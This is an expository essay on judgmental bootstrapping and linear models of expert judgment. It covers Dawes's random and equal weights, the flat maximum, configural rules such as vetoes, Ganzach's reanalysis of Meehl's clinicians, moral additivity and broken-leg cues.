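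In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, the statistician David Hand gives a lower limit on the correlation between any weighted average of the cues with positive weights and their plain average. An analyst can calculate this limit before fitting anything, by averaging each cue's correlations with all the cues, including its correlation of 1 with itself, and taking the smallest of these averages. With five cues that all correlate at 0.8, the limit is (1 + 4 × 0.8)/5, or 0.84, even for a policy that puts all its weight on one cue.

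Correlated cues make the plateau wider, but it exists without them. The admissions officer from the earlier sections had weights of 6 for grades, 2 for the test and 5 for references, and her cues were uncorrelated. A clone that ignored the test would still correlate at 0.97 with the correct clone, and so would one that raised the test's weight to 4.3. Waller showed in *Fungible weights in multiple regression* that with three or more cues, infinitely many alternative sets of weights fit equally well, all slightly worse than the best set.

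This helps people who only want predictions. A *Comment* on Hand's article describes how credit scorers use the freedom to choose a model on other grounds, such as how well it will hold up when the population of borrowers changes. They even prefer cues that make the maximum flatter. But a good fit is not enough to recover a particular loan officer's trade-offs, because it leaves much of the choice of weights to the analyst.

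### Random weights against experts

The flat maximum also changes how we should interpret the success of judgmental bootstrapping. Clones are often more accurate than the experts they copy because they are consistent. We can test whether the expert's weights also contribute to this accuracy by giving a model other weights.

Faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 psychology graduate students on a scale from dropping out in academic difficulty to outstanding. Dawes tried to predict these ratings from three cues: the students' Graduate Record Examination scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their undergraduate institution. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the faculty's. Regression weights estimated on half of the students and tested on the other half gave a correlation of 0.38. Standardizing the three cues and adding them with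 equal weights gave 0.48.

Equal weights beat the regression because they don't need to be estimated, and half of 111 students is too few to estimate weights well. The committee's figure of 0.19 is much less certain because it comes from only 23 of the 111 students. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, so on this evidence alone the committee might have been as accurate as the equal weights.

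The other comparisons in the same paper don't depend on those 23 students. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan fixed the sign of each weight in advance, so that every cue counted in the direction they expected, and drew the sizes at random. They built 10,000 of these models for each of five tasks. The table gives average correlations with the criterion. The last column gives the correlations for the weights that best fit the same data, which would do somewhat worse on new cases.

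| Task | Judges | Clones | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

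A model with random weights is as consistent as a clone, so any difference in their performance comes from the weights. Random weights did better than the judges' weights in three of the five tasks, and equal weights did better than the judges' weights in all five.

Dawes had argued that a clone works by extracting valid principles that the judge follows poorly. He took this back in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), writing "I was wrong", after he had asked a research assistant to try random weights. He admitted, though, that he wasn't quite willing to give up the idea.

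The admissions officer's case follows the same pattern. The correct weights for predicting research were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which sum to 1. With three uncorrelated cues, random weights drawn as Dawes and Corrigan drew them have an average validity of half that sum, or 0.50. Equal weights have a validity of the sum divided by √3, or 0.58. Her clone's validity is 0.53, which is higher than her own but only slightly above the average for random weights and below that of equal weights.

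Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the test with hiring decisions. Their three samples covered 847 candidates for management jobs at a financial services company and a food retailer. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. The criterion was a supervisor's later rating of the candidate's job performance. Yu and Kuncel drew seven positive weights at random, applied them to every candidate in a sample, and repeated this 10,000 times.

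The random weights were more accurate than the experts in 76.8% of the runs at the financial company and in every run in both samples from the food retailer. The experts' correlations with job performance were 0.17, 0.16 and 0.13 in the three samples, while the random weights averaged 0.18, 0.34 and 0.24. When the researchers drew new weights for each candidate instead of keeping one set, the averages fell by about half, to 0.09, 0.16 and 0.12. Both procedures draw their weights from the same range, so this comparison isolates the effect of consistency.

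The percentages come from runs that changed the weights but kept the same candidates, so even winning every run doesn't mean that the result would hold for other candidates. At the financial company, the average difference was only 0.01. Yu and Kuncel also had too few candidates per psychologist to evaluate each psychologist separately, so they pooled the ratings of 23 to 30 psychologists in each sample. Disagreements between psychologists therefore reduced the experts' accuracy, as did each psychologist's own lapses.

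Even with these reservations, the two studies suggest that a clone's beating the judge is no evidence that the judge's weights were wise or that the analyst recovered them, although bootstrapping research seems to invite that inference. If almost any consistent weights with the right signs can beat a judge, a clone with the wrong weights would probably have beaten the judge too.

Whether simple weights predict better than regression weights is a separate dispute. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, compared them on large real and artificial datasets and concluded that simple weights are better in almost any situation a social scientist is likely to meet. *Simpler Isn't Better* reached the opposite conclusion from simulations designed to be more realistic. Both papers compare ways of predicting an outcome, and the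 expert's own weights could differ from whichever weights predict it better.

### Choosing the cues

A defender of experts can reply that random weights still depend on expertise, because somebody had to choose the cues and decide which way each one should count. If Dawes and Corrigan had drawn the signs at random too, the average correlation with the criterion would have been zero. In Yu and Kuncel's study, the formula used the psychologists' own ratings of leadership and communication, which took skill to make.

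Dawes accepts this reply and makes it part of his own position. He argues that people are good at selecting and coding information but bad at combining it. He notes that chess grandmasters consider no more moves than lesser experts do, but they know which moves to look at. Einhorn's pathologists also fit this description, since they coded useful features but combined them badly. If every weight in a clone has the same sign as that feature's correlation with survival, the clone's correlation with survival must be positive. The pathologists' clones had almost no correlation with survival, so at least some of their weights probably had the wrong sign, and a flat maximum can't prevent the loss of accuracy this causes.

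The reply is a good defense of experts, but it doesn't do much to support the claim that a clone has an expert's weights. The defense is that the expert knows what counts for and against an applicant. Two people can agree completely about that and still disagree about how much good references should compensate for poor grades. Also, the analyst usually chooses the cues in policy capturing, so the analyst deserves some of the credit for knowing what counts.

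A 1974 dispute over police ammunition in Denver shows when the trade-offs start to matter. The police wanted a bullet more likely to stop an attacker, and opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers which qualities mattered and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on each one. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. The bullet that scored highest had more stopping power and a lower risk of injury than the one the police were using, and the city council accepted it.

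Dawes presents the case as a success for simple addition, but he mentions in a footnote that only eight bullets were worth considering. For each of the others, some rival was at least as good on both qualities and better on at least one. Any positive weights would therefore have led to one of the eight. Among those eight, more stopping power always came with a higher risk of harm, as in the bottom row of the two-officer table. Weights hardly matter for ruling out bad options, but they determine which good option is chosen. An admissions committee may face a similar choice among its finalists if those with weaker grades got that far because of their strong test scores.

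### Paramorphic representation

So far we have assumed that the expert has a set of weights to find. But Hoffman (1960) pointed out in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* that even an equation that predicted every judgment perfectly wouldn't reveal how the judge had reached it.

Hoffman took his term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so they have the same chemical formula, but their crystals have different structures. Mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite. The formula is correct and helps predict how the substance will behave in certain tests, but it leaves out the structure. Hoffman thought a regression equation describes a judge in the same incomplete way.

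He gives an example with two cues, X and Y. One equation for the judgment is X + Y, and another is the positive square root of X² + Y² + 2XY. The second is the square root of (X + Y)², so the two give the same answer whenever X + Y isn't negative, even though they look like different mental procedures. No further judgments could show which one the judge was using. The flat maximum is less of an obstacle, because the officers with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 disagree about some applicants, and an analyst who finds enough of them can tell the two policies apart.

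Hoffman also shows that a cue can receive a large fitted weight even if the judge never saw it. Suppose an officer judges applicants partly by their class rank, which the analyst has left out of the model. The model instead includes grades and the college's leniency, and grades reflect class rank and leniency in equal parts. The officer's scores correlate at 0.4 with grades and not at all with leniency. With Hoffman's numbers, the regression gives grades a standardized weight of 0.8 and leniency a weight of −0.57, because subtracting leniency from grades recovers class rank. The equation predicts the officer's scores as well as these cues allow, but an analyst who concluded that she penalizes lenient colleges would be wrong.

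Hoffman proposed a different measure of importance, which multiplies each cue's weight by the cue's correlation with the judgments and divides by the squared multiple correlation. In this example it gives 1 for grades and 0 for leniency. That is closer to what the officer does, though it still attributes the influence of class rank to grades. When cues correlate, the weight measured for a cue depends partly on the formula the analyst uses to define weight.

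### How many judgments are enough?

Regression can do better than a bare comparison of scores, because it estimates each weight and shows how uncertain the estimate is. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment*, explains what this uncertainty depends on. If the judgments and cues are standardized, the standard error of a weight is:

√[(1 − Rs²) / ((1 − Rc²)(m − k − 1))]

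Here m is the number of cases, k is the number of cues, and Rc² is the share of the cue's variance that the other cues can predict. The estimate is more precise when there are more cases, the judge is more consistent, and the cues are less correlated.

Suppose the officer who weights grades at 0.7 and the test at 0.3 scores 88 files, the average in Karelaia and Hogarth's review, and her consistency is 0.81. If the cues correlate at 0.8, the expected difference between the two fitted weights is 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.74. The analyst could rule out her colleague's reversed weights, but not equal weights. If the cues are uncorrelated, the expected difference is 0.43, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.60. She would have to score about 430 files to get an interval that narrow with the correlated cues.

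Published rules of thumb give lower numbers. Dawes says regression weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per cue to predict new cases better than equal weights do. Beckstead cites Thomas Stewart's recommendation of at least 50 cases for four to ten uncorrelated cues, and more if the cues correlate, while Ray Cooksey suggested 80 or 90. These numbers partly reflect how many cases judges are willing to assess. Stewart found that most people can make 40 to 75 judgments an hour, so 430 files would take about six to 11 hours.

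Small samples can also make an expert appear to ignore cues. In a 1978 study by Ruth Phelps and James Shanteau, seven livestock judges rated the breeding quality of young female pigs. When the pigs were described by 11 uncorrelated cues, the judges appeared to use 10.1 of them on average. When the judges saw photographs, in which the cues were naturally correlated, they appeared to use only 0.9. Phelps and Shanteau attributed the difference to the correlations. But each judge had made 128 judgments from the descriptions and only 16 from the photographs, and the researchers counted a cue as used only if its effect was statistically significant. Beckstead calculated the size of the effects instead and found that 35 of the 77 were larger with the photographs. We therefore can't tell from the original count how many cues the judges ignored in the photographs. Beckstead's result doesn't prove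 that they used all 11, though, because effect sizes from 16 judgments are unreliable and tend to be too high.

An analyst can avoid correlated cues by inventing the cases, as Phelps and Shanteau did in their first experiment, but invented cases are less realistic. If grades and test scores vary independently, the officer will see many files with excellent grades and terrible test scores. She may suspect a mistake, or judge the file by a rule she would never need at work. Brunswik argued that researchers should give people cases that resemble the ones in their normal environment. But the cues in those cases are often correlated, and then the judgments contain little information about the weights.

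With enough data, even realistic cases can separate similar policies. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) examines 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Reviewers score each paper on several criteria and give it an overall rating. The method fits a flexible function that predicts the rating from the criterion scores, with a setting that pulls the function toward a weighted sum. When the researchers tested each setting on held-out reviews, the pure weighted sum had the largest error. No single expert will supply that many judgments, and the result describes reviewers as a group. But it is good evidence that these reviewers don't simply take a weighted sum of their scores, and that the effect of a higher score on one criterion depends quite heavily on the others.

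## What is lost when the expert judges by combinations of cues?

A weighted sum gives each cue the same weight in every case. In the admissions officer's equation, an extra standard deviation of grades is worth six points whether the references are glowing or terrible. Many experts say they don't judge like this. The officer might say that good references reassure her only when the grades are decent.

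Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, calls a judgment *configural* if the weight of one cue depends on the values of the others. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it can make a cue important even when it has no weight of its own. *The utilization of configural indicators in decision making* gives a numerical example that fits reference letters well. Suppose a letter's verdict on a student is right 90% of the time if the writer knows the student and 50% of the time, no better than chance, if the writer doesn't. Whether the writer knows the student doesn't by itself predict how the student will do, so a regression gives this cue a weight of zero. But an officer who trusts only letters from people who know the student uses the cue in every file.

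Configural rules often involve a threshold, as when an officer reads the references only if the grades are above some level. A *veto* is a threshold that decides the judgment by itself: below a certain test score, the officer rejects the applicant whatever else is in the file. Under a *conjunctive* rule, the judgment depends mainly on the lowest cues, so a strength can't make up for a weakness. Under a *disjunctive* rule, it depends mainly on the highest cues. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, suggests that a professional football player may succeed because of his best skill, while an obstacle-course runner is limited by his worst. A weighted sum is always *compensatory*, so enough of one cue can make up for a lack of any other.

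### The weaker of two cues

Suppose the officer scores each applicant by the weaker of two standardized cues, grades (x) and a test score (y). An applicant with grades of 2 and a test score of −2 gets −2, and an applicant who is average on both gets 0. Her rule is the average of the two cues minus half the gap between them:

min(x, y) = (x + y)/2 − |x − y|/2

A weighted sum can express the average but not the gap, because the gap is equally large whichever cue is higher. If the cues are independent and follow bell curves, the regression gives each cue a weight of 0.5 and replaces half the gap with its average value, which is 1/√π, or 0.56:

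clone = 0.5x + 0.5y − 0.56

| Grades | Test | Officer | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.56 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

The clone gives the first two applicants the same score, although the officer scores them two points apart. It still fits her scores well overall. The average of the two cues has a variance of 0.5, and half the gap between them has a variance of (1 − 2/π)/2, or 0.18. These two parts are uncorrelated, so the clone explains 0.5/0.68, or 73%, of the variance in her scores. The correlation between its scores and hers is the square root of 0.73, or 0.86, about as high as Hammond's figure for clinicians and their models.

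If the cues correlate at 0.8, the fit is even better. The variance of the average rises to (1 + 0.8)/2, or 0.9, and the variance of half the gap falls to 0.2 × 0.18, or 0.036, so the correlation between the clone and the officer becomes √(0.9/0.936), or 0.98. The officer's rule and the clone's two weights are the same as before, but fewer applicants have a gap wide enough to reveal the rule. When the cues are independent, about one applicant in 200 has a gap of four standard deviations or more, as in the second row of the table, compared with about one in four billion when the cues correlate at 0.8.

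The example also challenges the idea that a clone can have the same weights as the expert. For each applicant, the officer gives full weight to the weaker cue and none to the other. The clone's weight of 0.5 for grades is an average over all applicants, half of whom have grades as their weaker cue, and the officer never uses that weight for any single applicant.

### Meehl's conjecture

Paul Meehl, who collected the psychiatric data that Goldberg later used, thought configural judgment separated experienced clinicians from students. In an address that Ganzach quotes, he predicted that a linear formula for telling psychotic from neurotic patients would beat a "fledgling" clinician but lose to a skilled one. Students judge almost linearly, with poor weights and poor consistency, so a formula is better in every respect. Skilled clinicians have some of the same faults, but Meehl expected them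 to more than make up for these by reading the test scores as a pattern.

The weaker-cue example shows how consistent the skilled clinician must be to beat a linear clone. Suppose students' later research depends only on the weaker cue and luck, so the officer's rule is exactly right. If the cues are independent, her clone's correlation with later research is 0.86 times what she would achieve by applying the rule perfectly. Since she applies it imperfectly, she beats the clone only if her actual scores correlate with her own rule at more than 0.86. If the cues correlate at 0.8, she needs more than 0.98. An expert can therefore have the right configural rule but apply it so inconsistently that a linear clone is more accurate.

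The conjecture failed on Meehl's own data. In 1965 Goldberg tried many nonlinear rules on the patients' test scores, and none predicted the diagnoses as well as a formula that added three of the test's scales and subtracted two others. He reported further failures in 1969. Ganzach also mentions quite a few unpublished attempts to beat the formula, all unsuccessful. In 1971 Goldberg checked whether each of 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly used with the test predicted anything the linear model had missed. Only one did at the 5% significance level, fewer than the three or so expected by chance.

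Experience did not help either. Among Meehl's 29 clinicians, the 13 staff psychologists' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.285 on average and the 16 trainees' at 0.281. Both averages were far below the formula's 0.44.

### Brokers and radiologists

These results are mostly about what predicts a diagnosis. The clinicians might still have judged by patterns that didn't help them, and a clone meant to reproduce their verdicts would then need those patterns.

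Researchers use analysis of variance to look for configurality in the judgments themselves. They invent cases that combine the cues in all possible ways, or in a carefully chosen fraction of them, so that they can separate each cue's average effect, called its main effect, from the effects of particular combinations. In 1968 Paul Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer used this method with radiologists who judged from X-ray signs whether stomach ulcers were malignant. According to Slovic's summary in *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (1968), the radiologists often used the signs configurally, but a linear combination of signs could still predict most of the variation in their diagnoses.

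Slovic then tried the method on two stockbrokers. Analysts in their field claim that a change in a stock's price can't be interpreted without knowing the volume of trading. One of the brokers picked 11 cues from standard company reports, and Slovic reduced each one to two levels, such as high or low yield. All the combinations would have made 2,048 imaginary companies, so he used a sixteenth of them, or 128. Each broker rated these on a nine-point scale, from strongly recommending against buying to strongly recommending it, which took about ten hours.

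Main effects accounted for 72% of the variance in Broker A's ratings and interactions for 7%. For Broker B, the figures were 80% and 5%. Most researchers concluded from numbers like these that people judge more or less linearly. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a paper comparing language models with human annotators, repeats that conclusion.

Slovic drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. Shares of variance depend on the square of each effect, which makes small effects look even smaller relative to large ones. Broker A's largest main effect shifted his average rating by 2.17 points, and his largest interaction shifted it by 0.48. The interaction was 22% as large but explained only about 5% as much variance. When Slovic added up the sizes of the effects instead of their squares, interactions made up 27% of the total for Broker A and 19% for Broker B.

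Variance is the better guide to how often the clone's scores will be far from the broker's, and effect size is the better guide to how much a combination changes his judgment when it occurs. Slovic's case is weakened by the number of pairs he tested. With 11 cues there are 55 pairs, so about three interactions per broker should have looked significant by chance, and he found only six for one broker and five for the other. The best evidence that some were real is that two of them, both involving trading volume, appeared in almost identical form for both brokers, whose ratings of the 128 companies correlated at only 0.32.

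In 1970, Hillel Einhorn wrote formulas for noncompensatory rules so that they could be compared directly with the weighted sum. His "conjunctive" formula multiplied the cues instead of adding them. In a 1971 study, people ranked hypothetical jobs by cues such as income and the chance to pursue their interests, and this formula correlated better than the linear model with the rankings of 32 of the 37 participants. The same year, Goldberg found that the linear model did better for all 29 of Meehl's clinicians. But Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, pointed out that Einhorn's formula is actually compensatory. Cues of 1 and 9 have the same product as cues of 3 and 3, so a strength still makes up for a weakness. Comparing the formula's fit with the linear model's therefore couldn't show whether the participants or the clinicians were using a conjunctive rule.

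### Ganzach's reanalysis

Yoav Ganzach reanalyzed Meehl's data in the 1990s with a model better suited to finding these rules. The *scatter model* is a weighted sum plus a term for the standard deviation of the scores within a single patient's profile. With two cues, this standard deviation is half the gap between them, so the officer's weaker-cue rule is a scatter model in which the added term has a coefficient of −1. A positive coefficient means the judge goes mostly by the highest scores.

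The extra term was statistically significant for 25 of the 29 clinicians, and the four exceptions were all trainees. The clinicians gave more weight to whichever scores looked most pathological, and the staff psychologists did so more than the trainees, with average coefficients of 0.16 and 0.11. Earlier analyses of the same ratings, including one by Nancy Wiggins and Paul Hoffman in 1968, had found no systematic difference between the two groups. But the extra term added only 0.01 to the share of variance the model explained, which averaged 0.58, so an analyst who looked only at the overall fit would have left the term out.

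Ganzach attributes the pattern to professional training, which teaches clinical psychologists to look for pathology. He had found the reverse in an earlier study of child abuse cases. When one parent's attitude toward a child was adequate and the other's was poor, experienced social workers gave more weight to the adequate parent than laypeople did. He linked this to social work's emphasis on family strengths. In both professions, the experts' linear weights hardly differed from the novices'. Their learned focus on pathology or strengths showed up mainly in how they combined the cues, which a linear clone would miss.

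In *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995), Ganzach found that models with scatter terms fitted the clinicians' ratings better than a linear model did. In his 1998 paper, he tested whether two of these terms also helped predict the diagnoses. One measured the scatter of the scales associated with psychosis, and the other the scatter of the scales associated with neurosis. When he fitted the model to one group of patients and tested it on another, adding the two terms to Goldberg's five-scale formula raised the correlation with the diagnoses from 0.44 to 0.46. When he swapped the groups, it rose from 0.41 to 0.45.

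After 30 years of failed searches, the clinicians' own judgments had led to a nonlinear rule that worked. A simple explanation is that, under the diagnostic system of the time, a single strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, so the highest score was more informative than the rest. Some clinics had seen the test results before making their diagnoses, which could also explain why the rule worked, but it worked at least as well for the 300 patients whose clinics hadn't.

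The two terms also help to explain the clinicians' residual agreement, or C, which Goldberg had put at 0.08 on average without finding its source. Clinicians who relied more on the scatter of the psychotic scales had higher values of C, with a correlation of 0.57 across the 29 of them. (C can also come from cues that the model lacks, but the clinicians saw only the 11 scores that were in the model.)

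However, in an earlier analysis, Ganzach had found another pattern in how the clinicians' ratings combined the neurotic scales with the psychotic ones, and that pattern didn't predict the diagnoses. A clone that included every pattern would match the clinicians' ratings more closely, but it would reproduce this mistake along with the insight.

### Why a high correlation is weak evidence

Norman Anderson and James Shanteau argued in 1977 that a high correlation between a linear model and a person's judgments is poor evidence that the person judges linearly. Anderson (1977) supported this argument in *Note on functional measurement and data analysis* with five nonadditive experimental datasets. In one experiment, people judged the average grayness of two chips. If they had added the effects of the chips, a plot of their judgments against the shade of one chip, with a separate line for each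 shade of the other, would have shown parallel lines. Instead, the vertical distance between the top and bottom lines was more than twice as large at its widest as at its narrowest. An additive model still correlated with the judgments at 0.983. Across the five datasets, the correlations ranged from 0.964 to 0.9997.

Anderson explains that any halfway plausible model predicts low judgments for low cues and high judgments for high cues, which alone guarantees a high correlation. Testing the model therefore requires examining where its predictions differ from the data. He adds that he and Shanteau had found comparable correlations even with large crossover interactions, in which a cue raises the judgment at one level of another cue and lowers it at a different level.

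Birnbaum shows how this can happen with invented ratings that contain no error. When the first cue is at its lowest level, each step up in the second cue raises the rating by five points. When the first cue is at its highest level, each step lowers the rating by two. The best weighted sum adds 1.5 points per step whatever the level of the first cue, so it gets the direction wrong for some cases, yet it correlates with the ratings at 0.93. Einhorn's multiplicative formula reaches only 0.90, even though Birnbaum generated the ratings by multiplication. The formula fails because it assumes that the analyst has put the cues' zero points in the right place.

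Lines that aren't parallel don't prove that a judge is configural either. In the grayness study, the lines were parallel when people used an ordinary rating scale but not when they estimated magnitudes, so the way of answering probably caused the difference. But stretching or compressing the scale can't remove a crossover, because a crossover changes which of two cases the judge ranks higher.

Dawes defended linear models as predictors but didn't think they described how people reason. He argued that a weighted sum is usually a good approximation for prediction, even when the true relationships aren't linear, if those relationships are *conditionally monotone*. This means that we can scale the cues so that a higher value on each one predicts a higher outcome, whatever the values of the others.

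The weaker-cue rule meets this condition, since improving either cue never lowers the score, but some of the brokers' rules don't. For Broker A, a high dividend yield raised a company's rating by about 0.50 points if its profit margins were falling and lowered it by about 0.28 if they were rising. He explained that a company with good prospects usually reinvests its money, so a high dividend suggests that its growth is less promising. Because yield's average effect was only 0.11 points, a linear clone would treat it as nearly irrelevant, although it affected his ratings in both situations.

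### Rare vetoes

A veto is conditionally monotone too, but it can still cause serious trouble. Suppose a loan officer scores applicants with this equation, in which all three cues are standardized and independent:

score = 60 + 6 × income + 5 × savings + 2 × repayment record

She makes one exception. Anyone whose repayment record is in the worst 1% gets a score of 30, however rich they are.

If the loan officer is perfectly consistent, the best linear clone correlates with her scores at 0.96. The veto raises the fitted weight for the repayment record from 2 to about 2.7 and hardly changes the other two weights. The clone gives the average vetoed applicant about 53 points instead of 30. If the bank lends to the top four-fifths of applicants, the clone will agree with the officer on about 98% of decisions, but it will approve roughly half of the people she would have vetoed.

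Dawes's argument is about average accuracy, and by that standard the clone is fine. But if vetoed applicants are likely to be fraudsters, or if the veto is meant to protect someone, the average is the wrong standard, because nearly all of the harm comes from 1% of the cases. Anderson's test may also miss the veto. If an analyst invents applicants with "good" and "poor" repayment records, the lines will be perfectly parallel unless some of the poor records are bad enough to trigger the veto.

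### Can a flexible model learn the rule?

Nonlinear machine learning models can easily represent all the rules in this section. A neural network can calculate the weaker of two cues, x and y, as x − max(0, x − y), because many networks compute max(0, z) in each of their units. A decision tree can express a veto by splitting the cases at a cutoff. The difficulty is finding the right rule from a limited number of judgments.

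A rule that combines cues is much easier to detect if the analyst knows what to look for. Suppose the weaker-cue rule accounts for two-thirds of the variance in an officer's scores and the rest is noise. An analyst who suspects this rule can add the gap between the cues, |x − y|, to the regression as an extra cue. With 88 judgments, the average in Karelaia and Hogarth's review, the analyst has about a 70% chance of detecting the gap's effect even if the cues correlate at 0.8, and will almost certainly detect it if they are uncorrelated.

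An analyst who doesn't already suspect a particular combination has to search for one. Slovic's 11 cues form 55 pairs, so an equation with every cue and every pairwise interaction has 66 weights. If we fitted this equation to 88 judgments that were pure noise, we would expect it to explain 66/87, or 76%, of their variance, but it would be useless for new cases. Developers guard against this by penalizing complicated functions or by testing them on held-out judgments. These safeguards also make it harder to learn a rare exception. In 500 past decisions, a veto on 1% of applicants appears about five times, which may well be too few to distinguish it from noise.

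More data helps, as it did with the conference reviews, but one expert makes a limited number of judgments. One alternative is to pool judgments from several experts. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment: Communal Nonlinearity and Nonlinear Accuracy* proposes estimating the nonlinearity that a community of judges shares. Pooling makes faint patterns easier to detect, but it will hide a veto that only one officer uses.

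A more flexible search doesn't always find a more complicated rule. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a system that writes theories of human choice as short computer programs and tests them against people's behavior. For one study, the winning theory was still a weighted sum, in which people transformed each cue's stated reliability before using it as a weight. The other surviving theory combined a weighted sum with Take-The-Best, a noncompensatory rule that uses only the most reliable cue on which the options differ.

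Sometimes a better choice of cues makes a complicated model unnecessary. People who sort day-old chicks by sex learn by practicing on live birds under expert supervision, and the skill is reputed to be impossible to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recounts a 1987 study in which Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar taught beginners to look for one feature of a contour. After about a minute of instruction, the beginners' accuracy on 18 difficult photographs rose from 60.5% to 84%, and the share of variance in the experts' judgments that their answers could predict rose from 4% to 67%. An analyst who had coded the photographs by other features might have needed a complicated model to match the experts, even though the experts' judgments depended mostly on one cue.

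### Moral factors that may not add

Philosophers have debated the same issue in moral judgments. *The Significance of Value Additivity* calls value additive if the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. In 1903, G. E. Moore warned against assuming that value is additive. For example, a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well may beat a team of brilliant players who don't.

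The assumption matters because philosophers often test whether a factor is morally important by comparing two cases that are alike in every other respect. In James Rachels's example, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, while another finds his cousin already drowning and watches him die. The two men seem equally wicked, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

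In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objects that this conclusion doesn't follow. The inference assumes that each factor contributes separately and that the contributions add up to the verdict. Only then would a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases make no difference in any. If factors combine in some other way, the difference between killing and letting die could matter greatly in one situation and not at all in another. For example, if two factors multiply and one is zero, changing the other has no effect.

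A linear clone makes the assumption Kagan criticizes, that each factor has the same weight in every case. A hospital ethics committee, for example, might rate proposed operations by expected benefit and patient consent, but count a large benefit in favor of operating only if the patient consents. A weighted sum gives consent a fixed number of points, so a large enough benefit will outweigh a refusal. If doctors rarely propose operations to patients who refuse them, few past cases could reveal the mistake.

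*Particularism and Moral Theory*, by Cullity and Holton, discusses weak particularism, a view that goes further than Kagan's objection requires. It holds that some considerations count in favor of an action in one context and against it in another, while others always count the same way. Pleasure usually counts in an action's favor, but a torturer's pleasure may make the torture worse. If this view is right, some moral factors fail Dawes's condition in the same way as the broker's dividend yields. Dawes's defense of linear models is also harder to apply to moral judgments, because it depends on predicting an outcome accurately, and many moral judgments have no outcome to predict.

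Adding has some merit because it fits the experience of deliberation, in which considerations seem to favor different sides and the stronger side wins. A defender can also treat pleasure in someone else's pain as a separate factor with a negative weight, much as coding the right contour worked for the chicks. But to create that factor, the analyst must already know that the person judges this pleasure differently from other pleasure.

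## What happens to facts the expert notices and the model does not see?

The clones discussed so far included the cues the expert was combining, but an expert who sees the whole case may also respond to a fact that isn't among those cues. Paul Meehl gave the standard example in a 1954 book. A sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the movies, and it gives Professor X a probability of 0.84 for Friday night. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke his femur a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knows about the cast will ignore the equation. Psychologists call such a rare, decisive fact a *broken-leg cue*.

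Facts the model does not see may each be rare, but there are many different ones, and together they could affect a sizable share of cases. Grove and Meehl (1996) make this point in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, although they firmly favor formulas. Suppose 200 different facts could each overturn a prediction, and each turns up independently in one case in 1,000. About 18% of cases will contain at least one of them, but an analyst with 500 past cases has only a 39% chance of having seen any particular one.

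A regression estimates a cue's weight by comparing cases that differ on that cue. If the data has no column for broken legs, the regression can't estimate a weight for them. If the column exists but every entry is zero, any weight would fit the data equally well.

### Do experts overrule formulas wisely?

Experts rarely beat formulas even when they have more information, which suggests that they don't reliably spot broken legs, the decisive facts that a formula leaves out. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies that compared formulas with clinicians and other judges. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinician in eight, and the other 64 were roughly ties, meaning the difference was smaller than about 50% versus 60% correct. In most of the studies the clinician had all of the formula's information and more, and in none did the formula have more than the clinician.

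In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, college counselors predicted freshmen's grades. They had personality and interest test results, an eight-page form and an interviewer's notes, and they interviewed each student themselves. An equation that used only high school grades and an aptitude test score predicted women's grades about as well as the counselors did, and men's grades better.

Grove and Meehl conclude that if clinicians aren't more accurate than a formula overall, they can't be right more often than wrong when they depart from it. When a clinician and a formula make the same yes-or-no prediction, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree.

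This doesn't prove that clinicians misjudge broken legs, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge. Clinicians also depart from formulas because they weight ordinary facts badly or inconsistently, and those errors could hide a smaller number of good decisions. Suppose a formula is right in 700 of 1,000 cases and a clinician disagrees with it in 200. In 20 of these she has noticed a broken leg, and she is right 18 times. In the other 180 she is being inconsistent, and she is right 62 times. She makes 660 correct predictions in total, 40 fewer than the formula. If she ignored broken legs, she would make 644. If she followed the formula except when she saw a broken leg, she would make 716. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had examined this possibility.

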